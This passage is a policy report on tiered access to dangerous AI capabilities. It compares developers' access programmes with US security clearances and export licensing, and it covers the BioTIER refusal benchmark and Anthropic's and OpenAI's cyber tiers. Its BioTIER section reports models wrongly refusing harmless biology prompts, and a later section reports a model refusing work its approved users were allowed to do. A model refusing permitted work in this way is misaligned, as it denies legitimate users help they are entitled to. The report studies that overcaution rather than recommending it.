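# Tiered access to dangerous AI capabilities, modelled on security clearances and export licences

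## What tiered access is, and the systems it copies

Tiered access gives users different levels of an AI model's capabilities, depending on who they are and what they need. Developers apply it to dual-use capabilities, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help engineers fix them or criminals exploit them. The AI company Anthropic sells one such model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two share the same underlying model, and the difference is the safeguards around Fable. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

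Since the early 1950s, the US government has used security clearances to decide who can see which secret documents. It does something similar for sensitive technology through export licences. Anyone designing access tiers for an AI model can borrow from both systems.

### One model, two levels

Everything a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. Whoever has a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. The developer of an open-weight model offers the weights for download, so anyone can get a copy. Fable and Mythos are hosted models, which run on the provider's or a cloud company's computers. Users reach them through an app or an API, the interface through which other software sends requests. Every request therefore passes through machines that the user does not control, where the provider can inspect it.

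Separate programs called safeguard classifiers inspect requests or answers and block those in a restricted category. When Anthropic launched the first Fable and Mythos pair in June 2026, it set Fable's classifiers to flag cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic told users about the switch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the classifiers, though Anthropic diverted most requests in biology and chemistry. It also admitted that the classifiers would catch some harmless questions.

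Anthropic lifted safeguards for approved users according to their field. Cyberdefenders got the model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned a version for biologists that would drop the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. An access programme is a developer's scheme for vetting users and loosening safeguards for those it approves. Several now exist, with their own tiers.

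The levels differ only in a layer of software, so a developer can add or move a level without training a new model. Attackers can target the same layer with jailbreaks, which get a model to give what its safeguards should block. A jailbreak is universal if it works across a whole restricted field.

### From staged release to structured access

OpenAI faced an early version of the problem in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs of text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the company's worry that people would use it to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI published the model's four sizes one at a time over nine months, a method it called staged release. The version with 124 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the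 weights) came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Bigger versions wrote better, so OpenAI expected them to be more dangerous, and it used each interval to look for misuse of the versions already out.

OpenAI also had a smaller arrangement that looks more like today's tiers. It gave four research institutions early access to the larger versions of GPT-2, under a non-commercial legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both. Cornell University studied how readily people believed the model's text, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. In August 2019 OpenAI predicted that staged release combined with such partnerships would become a key foundation of responsible publication in AI.

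The partners' findings were mixed. The Middlebury group showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Cornell's respondents gave the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so the last increase in size seemed to add little. OpenAI published the full model in November, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That finding deserves only modest weight, because OpenAI had watched public forums, where amateurs talk, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that state-backed groups are much harder to observe. By then, students at two universities had rebuilt GPT-2 independently, and one group had published its copy, so withholding the original could no longer keep the capability from a determined user.

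RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from a British defence think tank, treats the restrictions of 2026 as a consolidation of the staged release that OpenAI began in 2019. The restrictions do descend from that practice, but staged release only delays full access. After the last stage, anyone can get the weights, and nobody can recall them. The delay may also fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

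Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) named the alternative and set out a theory of it. Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled service without giving them the model itself. The paper explicitly excludes GPT-2 because its smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it.

Shevlane's scheme needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model, for what purpose, and which capabilities they can use. These controls can be built into the software or the process for granting access. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and turn away those who plan to use it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the model, such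 as by retraining it, or by building a copy.

The argument rests on the fact that all software, including a file of weights, is both information that people can copy and study and a tool that does work when run on a suitable computer. A developer can give people limited use of the tool while keeping the information. Shevlane thought that withholding pieces of the information was a poor substitute, because with dual-use technology there is no point at which a user knows enough to do good but too little to do harm. Microsoft researchers tried to find such a point with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text, by publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to make it write. Users who found replacement code online had a working chatbot, and the rest could do nothing with the model. Shevlane also objected that a developer cannot take back information it has disclosed,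 and that recipients can pass it on.

A hosted service eases all three difficulties. The developer can set rules for queries, watch for violations, limit how many requests each user makes, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI was already doing some of this with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It considered some proposed uses generally safe, forbade others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. Shevlane also mentioned in passing that a developer could offer tiered access to different types of actors.

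Critics object that tiered access puts power in the hands of AI developers. Shevlane replied that open release would not spread that power either. Each user would be free to use the technology as they liked but would have no say over how others used it. Collective control would require governments or independent bodies to set the rules for access. The reply is sound but limited, because it depends on someone building those institutions, and developers will set the rules until then.

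### Classification and clearance

The US government classifies information before deciding who may see it. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets only designated officials classify information. The information must belong to the government or be under its control, and it must fall within one of eight subject areas, which include weapons of mass destruction and the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. The official sets the level by estimating how much unauthorised disclosure would damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe that damage. Information is Confidential if the expected result is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". If there is significant doubt about the level, the lower one applies.

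A clearance is an official finding that the government can trust a person with classified information up to a given level. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), it makes the holder eligible for access but does not grant access by itself. People cannot apply for themselves, so a federal agency must sponsor them for a job that requires a clearance. Investigators then examine the person's background, and the agency judges the results. The government reinvestigates holders periodically and monitors them continuously for as long as the clearance lasts.

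To read a particular file, the cleared person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that a specific task requires the file. Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acronyms and Definitions*, an authorised holder of the information decides whether that need exists. If the agency misjudged the person's character, a colleague who holds the file can still limit the harm by withholding documents that the person's task doesn't require.

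Some information needs tighter control than three clearance levels provide. It is held in compartments, each of which requires its own approval in addition to a clearance. Sensitive Compartmented Information covers intelligence sources and methods, and special access programmes cover particularly sensitive projects. Unless a statute requires a special access programme, senior officials may create one only after finding that the threat to specific information is exceptional and that the normal criteria for access at that level will not protect it. They must keep the number of people with access reasonably small and review the programme every year. Anthropic similarly separates cyber from biology access, so approval in one field does not give access in the other.

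Private firms do much of the government's classified work, so the government clears companies as well as people. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the conditions. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, which cannot apply for itself. The company also needs a legitimate government reason for access, a place of business in the United States, a record of lawful business conduct, and cleared people in its key security posts. It must not be under foreign control to a degree that conflicts with the national interest.

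The cleared company then sponsors its staff. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the company determines which employees need classified information for a contract and requests clearances for them, but the government decides who is eligible. The company must keep its requests to the minimum and may not build "a cache of cleared employees" for future use. When the government suspends or revokes someone's eligibility, the company must immediately cut off that person's access. These rules also address insiders, meaning people with authorised access who misuse it or let others use it. (The federal definition is wider and covers all cleared contractor personnel with authorised access.) The cleared company is the closest official model for an AI developer that wants to approve a hospital or a bank and let it name its own users.

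### Export licensing

Security clearances cover secrets that the government controls, whereas export licensing covers privately owned goods, software and know-how, most of which are legal to sell at home. Export licensing is therefore in some ways more similar to an AI access programme. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the licensing system for dual-use items.

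An exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, which describes items by technical characteristics, such as the precision of a machine tool, and gives the reasons for controlling each. The exporter then checks whether those reasons require a licence for the destination country, since an item may need a licence for some countries but not others. If a licence is needed, the exporter files an application naming the item, the buyer, any middlemen and the intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security consults other departments, including Defense, State and Energy, and then approves the application, with or without conditions, or refuses it.

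End-use and end-user rules apply whether or not an item is on the list. An ordinary pump sold to a dairy needs no licence, but it may need one if the seller knows it will go to a chemical weapons plant. The government also publishes the names of organisations to which sales need a licence. The Commerce Department can also send an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a named transaction now needs an export licence. The letter takes effect without a new public regulation, so it is quick, and outsiders may never see the reasoning. In June 2026 the department also sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

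If a company in the United States shows controlled technology to a foreign employee or visitor, American law counts this as an export to the person's own country, even though nothing has crossed a border. This is called a deemed export. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Export* applies the rule to technology and to source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but exempts object code, the form that machines run. The person's country is the one where they most recently took citizenship or permanent residency, according to a primer on JD Supra, a site for law firms' publications. The rule does not cover permanent residents of the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. A laboratory that employs foreign researchers may therefore need a licence before showing them its own work.

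### Four jobs, and one difference

Both systems do the same four jobs, and an AI scheme has to do them too.

| Job | Classification and clearance | Export licensing | AI access scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the thing | Three levels by expected damage, plus compartments | A control list based on technical characteristics | Categories of capability, such as writing exploits |
| Sort the people | Background investigation of sponsored individuals; separate checks on companies | Country, nationality and named end users | Vetting of organisations and individual users |
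| Limit the use | Need to know and nondisclosure agreements | End-use rules and licence conditions | Approved purposes and safeguard classifiers |
| Detect and punish breaches | Continuous checks, revocation, prosecution | Record-keeping, inspections, fines, prosecution | Monitoring of requests, closure of accounts |

Governments investigate people closely before granting them security clearances, then rely heavily on their discretion. When licensing exports, governments usually know far less about the individuals involved and base their decisions mainly on the item, the destination and the declared purpose. A private developer can copy either system, but it has less power to punish violations because it can close an account or sue but cannot prosecute anyone.

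The biggest weakness in the comparison is that a document holds fixed information, while a model produces new information on request. Federal rules accordingly define access as the ability and opportunity "to gain knowledge of classified information". An official can read a whole document before choosing its level, but nobody can read in advance everything that a model might write. The developer has to rate a capability from samples of the model's behaviour, and each new request may draw out something that no tester saw. A provider that hosts the model can partly compensate by checking the purpose of every request and cutting the user off if necessary, whereas a reader who has seen a secret keeps it. The provider loses that control once the weights leave its computers, because they can be copied as easily as a document and will keep producing answers for whoever runs them.

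## Deciding which capabilities to restrict, and for how long

Before anyone marks documents for a US government programme, such as a new missile, officials write a classification guide so that everyone marks information the same way. Under federal rules, the guide lists each item that needs protection, its classification level, a short reason, and the date or event that will end the protection. An AI developer could write a similar guide to a model's capabilities.

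| Part of a government guide | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| Item | A specific task, such as turning an unpatched software flaw into a working attack |
| Level | The users who may have it, such as vetted security teams |
| Reason | The harm from misuse and the test results that show the model can help |
| Release | A review date, or an event such as a freely available model catching up |

The items in a guide to restricted capabilities have to be narrow. "Cybersecurity" covers explaining how a firewall works as well as breaking into a hospital's network, and a guide that restricted both would be useless to most of the people it affected.

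### Tests for a restriction

Five questions help in deciding whether to restrict a capability and for how long: how severe misuse could be, how much the model adds to what people can already do, how much defenders need the capability, whether the provider can restrict it without blocking ordinary work, and how long the restriction will matter.

The severity of the risk depends more on the task than on the field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) treats predicting a protein's structure, designing a working protein, generating a genome and building a dangerous organism as separate achievements. A dangerous organism would probably also need traits such as efficient spread or resistance to treatment. The paper would therefore focus restrictions on capabilities tied to large-scale harm and leave most biological design unrestricted.

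Uplift is what a model adds to other available tools, and it varies with the task and the user. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 153 people tried laboratory tasks related to building a virus. Access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve task completion. In a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI help were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. On that evidence, help with digital design is a better candidate for restriction than general laboratory coaching. But the trial used models that are now old, and people with some training may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers.

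Defenders' needs differ sharply between cybersecurity and biology. A software company can fix a newly found flaw within days or weeks, so withholding a flaw-finding model from everyone would also stop defenders from using it to find and fix flaws. In biology, few people have a defensive reason to ask how to obtain a live pathogen.

Government guides do not cover how to separate dangerous work from ordinary work, because an official can black out a paragraph. A developer cannot remove attack skills as neatly from a model that writes good code, but it can restrict what reaches the user. In August 2026 Anthropic let business customers scan their own code with Claude Mythos 5 without letting them talk to the model. According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, and have no way to ask for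 an attack.

Finally, a restriction loses much of its value once a comparable model is available without safeguards. Finding software flaws scores high on severity and uplift, but defenders need this capability and competitors will soon match it, so a short restriction with many approved users makes sense. Help with obtaining pathogens warrants a long restriction with very few approved users.

### What developers' thresholds trigger

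Developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds at which the developer must add protections. For biology, Anthropic has one threshold for models that can help people with basic technical training pursue known weapons, and a higher one, CB-2, for models that can help experts pursue novel weapons. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help with known weapons but fell short of CB-2. Anthropic applied protections equivalent to its AI Safety Level 3, which combines filters on weapons-related requests with tighter security for the model's weights.

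OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The April 2025 version of its framework defined High cyber capability as removing existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws. A High rating requires safeguards before release, and for GPT-5.5 OpenAI cited additional protections around vulnerability research that the model carries out as an agent. Google DeepMind uses an alert threshold as an early warning. Gemini 3 Pro reached this threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not the critical level above it, and Google added safeguards as a precaution.

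These thresholds determine when a model needs protection, but not which requests to block or for whom. They also don't determine when to lift the restrictions, because a model that has crossed a threshold remains past it no matter how many competitors' models cross it too.

### BioTIER: sorting requests

Marshall and colleagues, most of whom work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, try to draw the missing line for biology. BioTIER is a benchmark that sorts requests into three sets and attaches an access rule to each:

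- **Catastrophe Avoidance** holds the most dangerous topics, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens or evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Developers should remove this material from training data and refuse such requests from everyone except a few vetted researchers who test whether the removal worked.
- **Biomedical DURC** (dual-use research of concern) includes detailed methods for engineering viruses and measuring pathogens. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could have access.
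- **Related Biology** covers ordinary biology and harmless questions about risky subjects. Models should always answer these.

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts, and reviewers had to agree on each one. The team ran each of 52 models ten times on every prompt. It counted a refusal as correct for the 398 prompts in the two restricted sets, and an answer as correct for the other 144.

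Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the restricted prompts, the highest share, but also refused nearly a quarter of the harmless ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the restricted prompts. A developer can make a model refuse more restricted prompts without making it refuse many more harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of restricted prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points.

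The categories would make a good first draft of a guide because they describe topics rather than whole fields, and tags mark the prompts about pathogens that governments already regulate. The boundaries are less settled. Marshall and colleagues describe the threshold of risk as a gradient, and the strictest Claude models' wrongful refusals clustered close to it. In the most dangerous set, nearly every developer missed one theme, which the researchers do not name, and most models answered all of its prompts. A developer could therefore adopt the category and still fail to recognise the requests that belong in it.

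The middle set needs a different kind of test, because BioTIER measures what an ordinary user gets and cannot show whether a verified scientist would receive an answer. It also doesn't grade the answers, which limits what it can show about uplift. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts. If those answers were good, another model's strict refusals would do little to stop someone willing to switch, but if they were poor, the refusals would still withhold valuable help.

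### MAIAM: sorting whole systems

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, put entire AI systems into tiers. "AI for Learning" is deliberately limited in capability and can have open weights. "AI for Exploration" is for research and development, with identity checks and monitoring that tighten as capability rises. "Full-Scale Frontier AI" is available only to vetted organisations, through structured access.

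An independent body would score each system from 1 to 3 on capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its domain (D), and declared use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest score decides the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A moderately capable agent that works unsupervised for long periods could therefore be placed in the top tier because of its autonomy alone. Toh and Jain want tests for dangerous capabilities to be the main factor separating the upper two tiers, but they do not give threshold scores. An assessor would have to take these from developers' own frameworks.

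Even with scores, the rule would restrict too much. Toh and Jain put any system offered for operational use in financial markets or aviation in the top tier, so a modest program that summarises market data for traders could need the same controls as a frontier model. A deeper problem is that under MAIAM a declared purpose cannot lower the tier set by a system's capability, so Claude Fable 5.2, like Mythos, would be available only to vetted organisations, despite its classifiers.

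MAIAM also reverses the government's rule of choosing the lower classification level when there is significant doubt. Toh and Jain would let assessors place a system one tier higher until its developer proves that it is safe. That is defensible for weights, which nobody can recall, but it is likely to cause overclassification of hosted services, where the provider can add a block within hours. MAIAM works better as a checklist of what to examine than as a way to draw boundaries inside a model.

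### How access to Mythos widened

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without citing a numerical threshold. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), based the decision on the model's ability to surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix important software before other developers built similar models. It later added that no company had safeguards strong enough for a public release.

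| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | Mythos Preview, after meeting security requirements |
| June | The public | Fable 5, with cyber and biology requests blocked |
| 21 August | Business customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product | Flaws and suggested fixes from Mythos 5, without direct access |
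| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify | Mythos 5.1 and other models with fewer blocks, at three access levels |

The order follows the tests fairly closely. The first partners maintained software that much of the world runs on. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) described a second group that included power, water and healthcare organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Fable then separated harmless uses from dangerous ones, and the scanning product separated fixes from attacks. Six months after launch, security professionals outside the partner organisations could apply for access.

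Nobody had set that timetable in advance. Anthropic had tied wider release to better safeguards, so an outsider in April could not have known whether the restriction would last two months or two years.

### What the head start achieved

Organisations that could fix their own code had impressive early results. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

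Patching open-source software was harder, because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and published running totals. A copy of the May figures preserved by Openwall (2026), a computer security project, shows 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 patched. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches. The share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched had tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

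The totals are not strictly comparable. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company stopped counting many duplicates in November. It had also sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without an independent check, so some of the unpatched flaws may be false alarms. Even so, the queue is real, since reviewers had confirmed 94% of the 6,376 candidates they had examined by November. Because most candidates had not been examined, subtracting those already reported from the 37,966 candidates would give a misleading measure of the queue.

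Severity is harder to judge than validity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, of the flaws scored by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. In May, outside reviewers had confirmed 62.4% of a larger sample as serious, so the true share probably lies between half and two-thirds. Garrity, whose employer sells vulnerability data, also found 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, although its dashboard listed 421. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. Withholding details of unpatched flaws is normal practice, but it prevents outsiders from checking the programme's main claim while the restriction is in force.

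The pace of fixes depended on how quickly people could work. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Models can write patches too, but a maintainer still has to check them. Extending the head start would therefore have helped open-source projects only if they also had more people to write and test fixes. Anthropic's initial support was up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. No published figure measures how many attacks the head start prevented.

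### How long before open-weight models catch up

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Open-weight models matter most, because users can remove their safeguards.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the older closed model that a new open-weight model matches. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched a closed model from February on short tasks, but only one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)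 also found GLM-5.2's overall cyber capabilities similar to those of the February model.

Neither estimate shows that open-weight models had caught up with Mythos Preview, which was a large jump in capability. Later in July, CAISI (2026) and AISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average. However, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

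Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks in August to test its safeguards. It then released them under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. Two weeks is about as long as a maintainer needs to patch one serious flaw. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Counting back from August, that puts it level with the best closed models from shortly before Mythos Preview.

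Even if open models lag behind hosted ones on average, they may have caught up on some tasks. Epoch AI's researchers used the open model GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Restricting that skill on hosted models now does little to stop attackers, although restricting the ability to find new flaws may still delay them. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 general benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. A developer that relies on public scores may lift a restriction too early.

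### Overclassification and expiry dates

Governments have long restricted too much information. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that security requirements "nurture overclassification", and it blamed incentives that penalised officials for sharing information and offered few rewards for doing so. In 2013, an audit by the Justice Department's inspector general did not find widespread misclassification, but it identified another cause in officials' persistent misunderstanding of the classification process.

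AI developers face similar incentives. A developer takes the blame if its model helps with an attack, while a biologist whose request is wrongly refused puts up with it quietly. Developers also have a reason to restrict less, since each blocked request may annoy a paying customer. Restrictions can also serve the developer's business. Blocking distillation, for example, may keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it also stops competitors from copying the product. The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information in order to restrain competition. A developer could adopt the same rule and publish its reasons for restricting a capability, so that others can challenge them.

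The order also makes officials choose a date or event for declassifying information when they classify it. If they cannot identify an earlier one, the default is ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information. In 1997 a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan went further, proposing that secrecy lapse after ten years unless the agency renewed it on the basis of current risks.

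Time limits on cyber restrictions would have to be set in months, because open-weight models are four to seven months behind. A developer could review each restriction after four months and loosen it by one level unless a named manager renewed it in writing. Access might widen from vetted organisations to individual professionals, and then to the public with monitoring. The developer could loosen a restriction sooner if independent tests showed that an open-weight model had caught up. The capability would still be as harmful, but restricting it would mainly burden defenders who follow the rules.

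Biology needs a different default. The executive order provides for automatic declassification after 25 years, but agencies can exempt information that would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. BioTIER's most dangerous set should be treated the same way, with regular reviews but no automatic release.

A restriction's expiry date should apply to a capability rather than a product, because products change too fast. On a benchmark of cyberattack scenarios, Anthropic reports scores of 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 67.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. A rule that restricted only models called Mythos would have missed Opus 5.5, which scored higher. An expiry date should also never trigger the release of a model's weights, because the developer could not undo the release.

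## What current access programmes ask of applicants

Developers often can't tell from the wording of a request whether the user means harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user asking a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could be the first step towards a patch or a break-in. Developers therefore ask applicants for access to restricted capabilities who they are, what work they do and how they protect their accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such access programmes for cybersecurity and biology.

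### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme for security professionals originally had one level, covering only its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026 the company replaced that level with three tiers, all of which now include Claude Mythos 5.2. The rules below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, its help page for applicants. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and a red team is a group that plays the attacker.

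| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
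| Evidence | Proof of identity or business registration, description of the work | Also proof of an established testing team or firm | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Security measures the applicant attests to | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, seven-day keys, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
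| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target decision time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
| US government role | None stated | None stated | Helps Anthropic review every application |

An API key is a password that software uses to access a hosted model. Phishing-resistant login relies on something a fake website cannot capture, such as a physical security key. Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login from 15 December 2026.

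At every tier, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The last ban applies only to people who reveal their intent. Anthropic also keeps users' data by default to check for misuse, although some organisations are exempt.

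The tier depends on the task rather than the applicant's importance. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access, and Anthropic recommends Defense Access for most such companies. Anthropic made an exception for its early partners, announcing in October that existing members of Project Glasswing, including infrastructure operators, would move to Specialized Access.

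For Red Team Access, the evidence varies with the type of applicant. An established testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as accreditation from the industry body CREST or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm with no such credential must supply all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
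- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

A company's in-house red team has to show that the company runs a serious security programme, for instance with a current ISO 27001 certificate. It also gives its name, leader and approximate headcount, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It shows its competence through certifications, published work or a redacted report. A government red team supplies all of this except the proof of a security programme.

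Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. Registry entries are quick to check, but they mostly show competence. A CVE credit is good evidence that a firm found a real flaw, but it does little to show that the firm's newest employee is honest. The right documents do not guarantee approval, though rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

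### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started earlier and has changed its scheme more often. It launched a pilot in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose safeguards sometimes blocked legitimate security work. Individuals could verify their identity to avoid some of those blocks, while researchers who wanted more permissive models had to apply to an invitation-only programme. OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, making or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing.

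In April OpenAI added tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model trained to refuse less. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, individuals applied by verifying their identity on a website, and companies applied through an OpenAI representative.

By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated them with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit for the flaw. It wrote one for a verified defender, along with a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was previewing with defenders of critical infrastructure, also built a tool to run the exploit against a live website.

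In August OpenAI renamed the upper levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. By the end of November it required a further approval to use its strongest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber. The table combines the rules from OpenAI's help pages and *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red | Red with GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, controlled research on flaws | As for Red |
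| Who can apply | Adults and organisations | Organisations | Red organisations |
| Checks | Identity check for individuals; business verification and a suitability review for organisations | Separate decision on eligibility | Separate approval for the model |
| Security measures | Hardware security key for individuals | Single sign-on | Also, by default, API requests only from approved network addresses |
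| Models with fewer refusals | Older general models, up to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Also the newest general models and GPT-5.6 Cyber | Also GPT-6 Cyber |

Blue and Red differ far more than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removed the separate safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself still refused. For example, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with a request for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts browser cookies. The test covers offensive work, so it does not show how much Blue helps with the defensive tasks it is meant for.

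Blue has also become less useful as OpenAI has released new models. Approved users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol they have the same safeguards as other customers. An organisation that wants looser safeguards on those models needs Red.

Individual applicants for Blue need a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October to meet the account-security requirements, a month later than the deadline it had announced in August. When an organisation applies, the identity-checking company Persona first verifies that it is a genuine business. OpenAI then assesses whether the organisation is suitable, and may ask about its security skills and planned work. Buying a contract does not guarantee access.

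### Starting broad or starting narrow

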